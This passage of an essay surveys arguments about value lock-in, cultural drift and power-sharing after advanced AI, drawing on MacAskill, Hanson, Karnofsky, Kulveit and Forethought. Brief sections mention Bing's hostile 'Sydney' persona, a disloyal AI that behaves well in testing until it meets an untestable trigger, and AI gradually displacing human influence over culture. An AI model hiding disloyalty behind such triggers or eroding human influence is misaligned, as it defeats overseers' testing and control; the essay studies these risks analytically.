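More worryingly, rulers or parents could choose the next generation's values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to support the regime would not need to watch them. Values could also become fixed in a free society if each generation passed on the morality of its day more exactly than parents can now. In the copying models, choosing values this way would lower the innovation rate instead of reversing departures one at a time.

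An institution that meant to leave people's beliefs alone might not be able to. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that aims to keep power, obey the population and avoid interfering with people's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. If it chose to interfere with beliefs, the lock-in of the institution would start to lock in the culture as well.

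### Culture that nobody steers

Capable AI could instead make culture change faster while people lost influence over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A custom that badly harms its followers tends to disappear when their community fails. If AI systems made most cultural works, decided which ones spread and formed much of the audience, a custom could thrive without people.

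Their early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, readily imitates Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because it fascinated people, so it is weak evidence that culture can evolve without them.

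Human culture might even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing traditional art than their ancestors had but are marginal in the countries where they live. AI could also produce and test harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

In this future, only people's lack of influence stays fixed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss could be effectively irreversible because each remedy depends on power that people are also losing. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They describe how this could happen but do not estimate how fast. Unlike earlier cultures, which people also did not choose as a whole, this one could survive without people.

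Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people might not notice the change, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. Asking people whether they felt disempowered would then be a poor test. Sahoo instead proposes an index that combines four measures:

- the share of widely seen cultural work that people make;
- the share of decisions about its distribution that people make;
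- how much people interact with one another instead of with AI;
- how varied AI output is compared with human work.

Regulators would have to step in if any measure fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. This rule could miss a slow decline. With a five-point limit, a measure could fall four points a year for ten years, 40 points in all, without triggering a review. A proposed minimum level of diversity in AI output would catch some cases. Sahoo provides no data, so it is unknown whether any of these measures is falling now.

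### Takeover or competition?

In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argued that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* confuses two ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops others from deviating. In the other, many groups compete until the values that spread best become the most common, without any ruler choosing them.

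Hanson argued that immortality would not be enough for a takeover, because many immortal beings could go on competing. It would not guarantee stable values either. Firms, clubs and cities can last indefinitely, but their values often change, and software often changes too. He therefore thought MacAskill's argument depended on a single AI rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considered unlikely.

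Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not need such a leap. An AI-run institution could restart its founders to settle a dispute, which cities and firms can't do. But they assume that the institution is already dominant, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. MacAskill later argued that a country with a small lead in AI could soon become far stronger than the rest if AI accelerated its own development. Hanson's objection therefore casts more doubt on whether anyone will gain such power than on whether they could keep it.

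### A single culture can still drift

Hanson later worried that the world's culture was changing in harmful ways. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. When there were many cultures, those that adopted damaging norms often lost out to their neighbours. Now there are few rival cultures, and peace and wealth let harmful norms survive. Hanson suspects that falling birth rates are one result.

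Hanson expects insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. A group of one million that doubled every 20 years would outnumber the world's present population after about 260 years. Hanson thinks the successors would then create a new shared culture that would also drift. Uniformity would keep returning, but no particular culture would last, much as one dominant variant replaces another in the copying models.

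The premise of a single world culture is doubtful because gaps between countries have widened in the World Values Survey, as *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* also reports. Hanson could reply that elites have become more alike even though national averages have not, but he would need separate evidence for that.

Far more capable AI might not stop cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests that AI minds could multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. Poverty and conflict would then weed out badly adapted AI cultures, as they once did human ones. But if people kept AI under tight control, it might not develop separate cultures, and Hanson expects that drift would continue for as long as the control lasted. The same kind of control that let AI enforce a fixed constitution could therefore leave the underlying culture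 drifting.

### Rival powers

Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* describes lock-in as a weak point in his earlier argument that this might be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove many causes of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their own societies. He considers competition between societies the cause most likely to remain. For example, a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

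He gives three ways it might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could become too strong to challenge, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or space settlements could be easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill adds that rivals could sign treaties that AI would enforce. Each side would have to verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

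If competition continues, its results may still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings might fill most of the galaxy. The population could then become more alike without any ruler choosing its way of life.

Karnofsky also suggests that lock-in may happen eventually even if most societies reject it. An open society could turn to lock-in in any year, while a society that wanted lock-in might need only a few years to make it permanent. This argument depends on the locked state being absorbing, meaning that a society can never leave it. If an open world had a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming locked each year, and a locked one had a 0.01 per cent chance of opening up, the world would be locked about 91 per cent of the time in the long run, but each locked period would end after 10,000 years on average.

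### Errors that every copy shares

Majority voting protects only against independent mistakes. If every copy misjudged the same 1 per cent of cases, the majority would be wrong in those cases too, however many copies voted. Copies of one original mind would share many flaws. Giving them information in different orders would reveal some of these flaws, but not a misunderstanding they all started with.

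Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest supervising the system whenever something like that appears and inspecting its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. They are also unsure whether hackers could cause worldwide damage to an institution that had centralised so much power.

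An institution would need an average risk of failure below about one in 9.5 million per year to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Even 1,000 years without a failure would show only that the yearly risk was probably below 0.3 per cent. No realistic track record could therefore justify confidence in million-year lock-in, so that confidence would have to come from understanding the system. Much less reliable institutions could still trap many generations. An error might also leave an institution in power but pursuing something its founders never intended.

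### Keeping options open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that could commit civilisation to one course. Its proposals include preventing autocracy after AGI arrives, postponing decisions about the governance of space, slowing AI-driven progress and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. The solar system could provide about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight, and the paper warns that a country or company with a brief technological lead could seize these resources and turn its lead into lasting dominance.

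With an expiry date, disagreement among a global body's members can end the body rather than preserve it. If ending a permanent body requires a two-thirds vote, it can survive with the support of just over one third of its members. If it instead expires after ten years unless two thirds vote to renew it, it needs about twice as much support to continue. But an expiry date does little if the body controls the armed forces and refuses to dissolve. Adaptive alignment, which loosens an AI assistant's influence over a user who has fallen behind, applies a similar idea to individuals.

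In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls the aim of keeping options open "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards an excellent future without choosing one in advance. Such a society would probably have many moral outlooks, a low risk of catastrophe and careful ways of making major decisions.

Hanson sees a danger in such plans, because a central power strong enough to protect debate or limit competition between values could also lock in its own values. MacAskill had already acknowledged a "lock-in paradox" in his book, in which some institutions must last to prevent a more complete lock-in. Institutions that protect people's right to change the rules are less dangerous than those that protect one answer to a moral question, but whoever enforces that right still needs considerable power.

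### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that roughly 10,000 to one million people should share power after rapid AI progress. In one of its models, a few people want to fill distant space with diverse, flourishing societies, which the essay treats as the right goal. Some rivals want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and everyone else cares little about distant space. The value achieved is the fraction of people in the two competing groups who belong to the first.

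The table shows the average result if one person in 10,000 belongs to each of these groups. The last column adds "destroyers", at a rate of one in a million, any one of whom would reduce the value to zero.

| People sharing power | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

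Having more people makes it more likely that somebody has the right goal, but also that somebody is a destroyer. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do that much damage, so it gives the last column less weight.

Sharing power also helps people cooperate and question their own views. If everyone values spending on a shared good only a thousandth as much as spending on their private aims, at least 1,000 people must contribute before each of them gains. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, but even 10 to 100 independent powerholders could challenge one another.

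The figures depend on rough guesses about how common each type of person is, and on one contestable view of what makes the future good. Forethought also leaves out fairness and the selection of ruthless people into power, and its best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than its models indicate. It assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the world's population. Ten thousand officials of one party could be far less diverse than 100 randomly chosen people, so limiting any one group's share of power might help more than adding powerholders.
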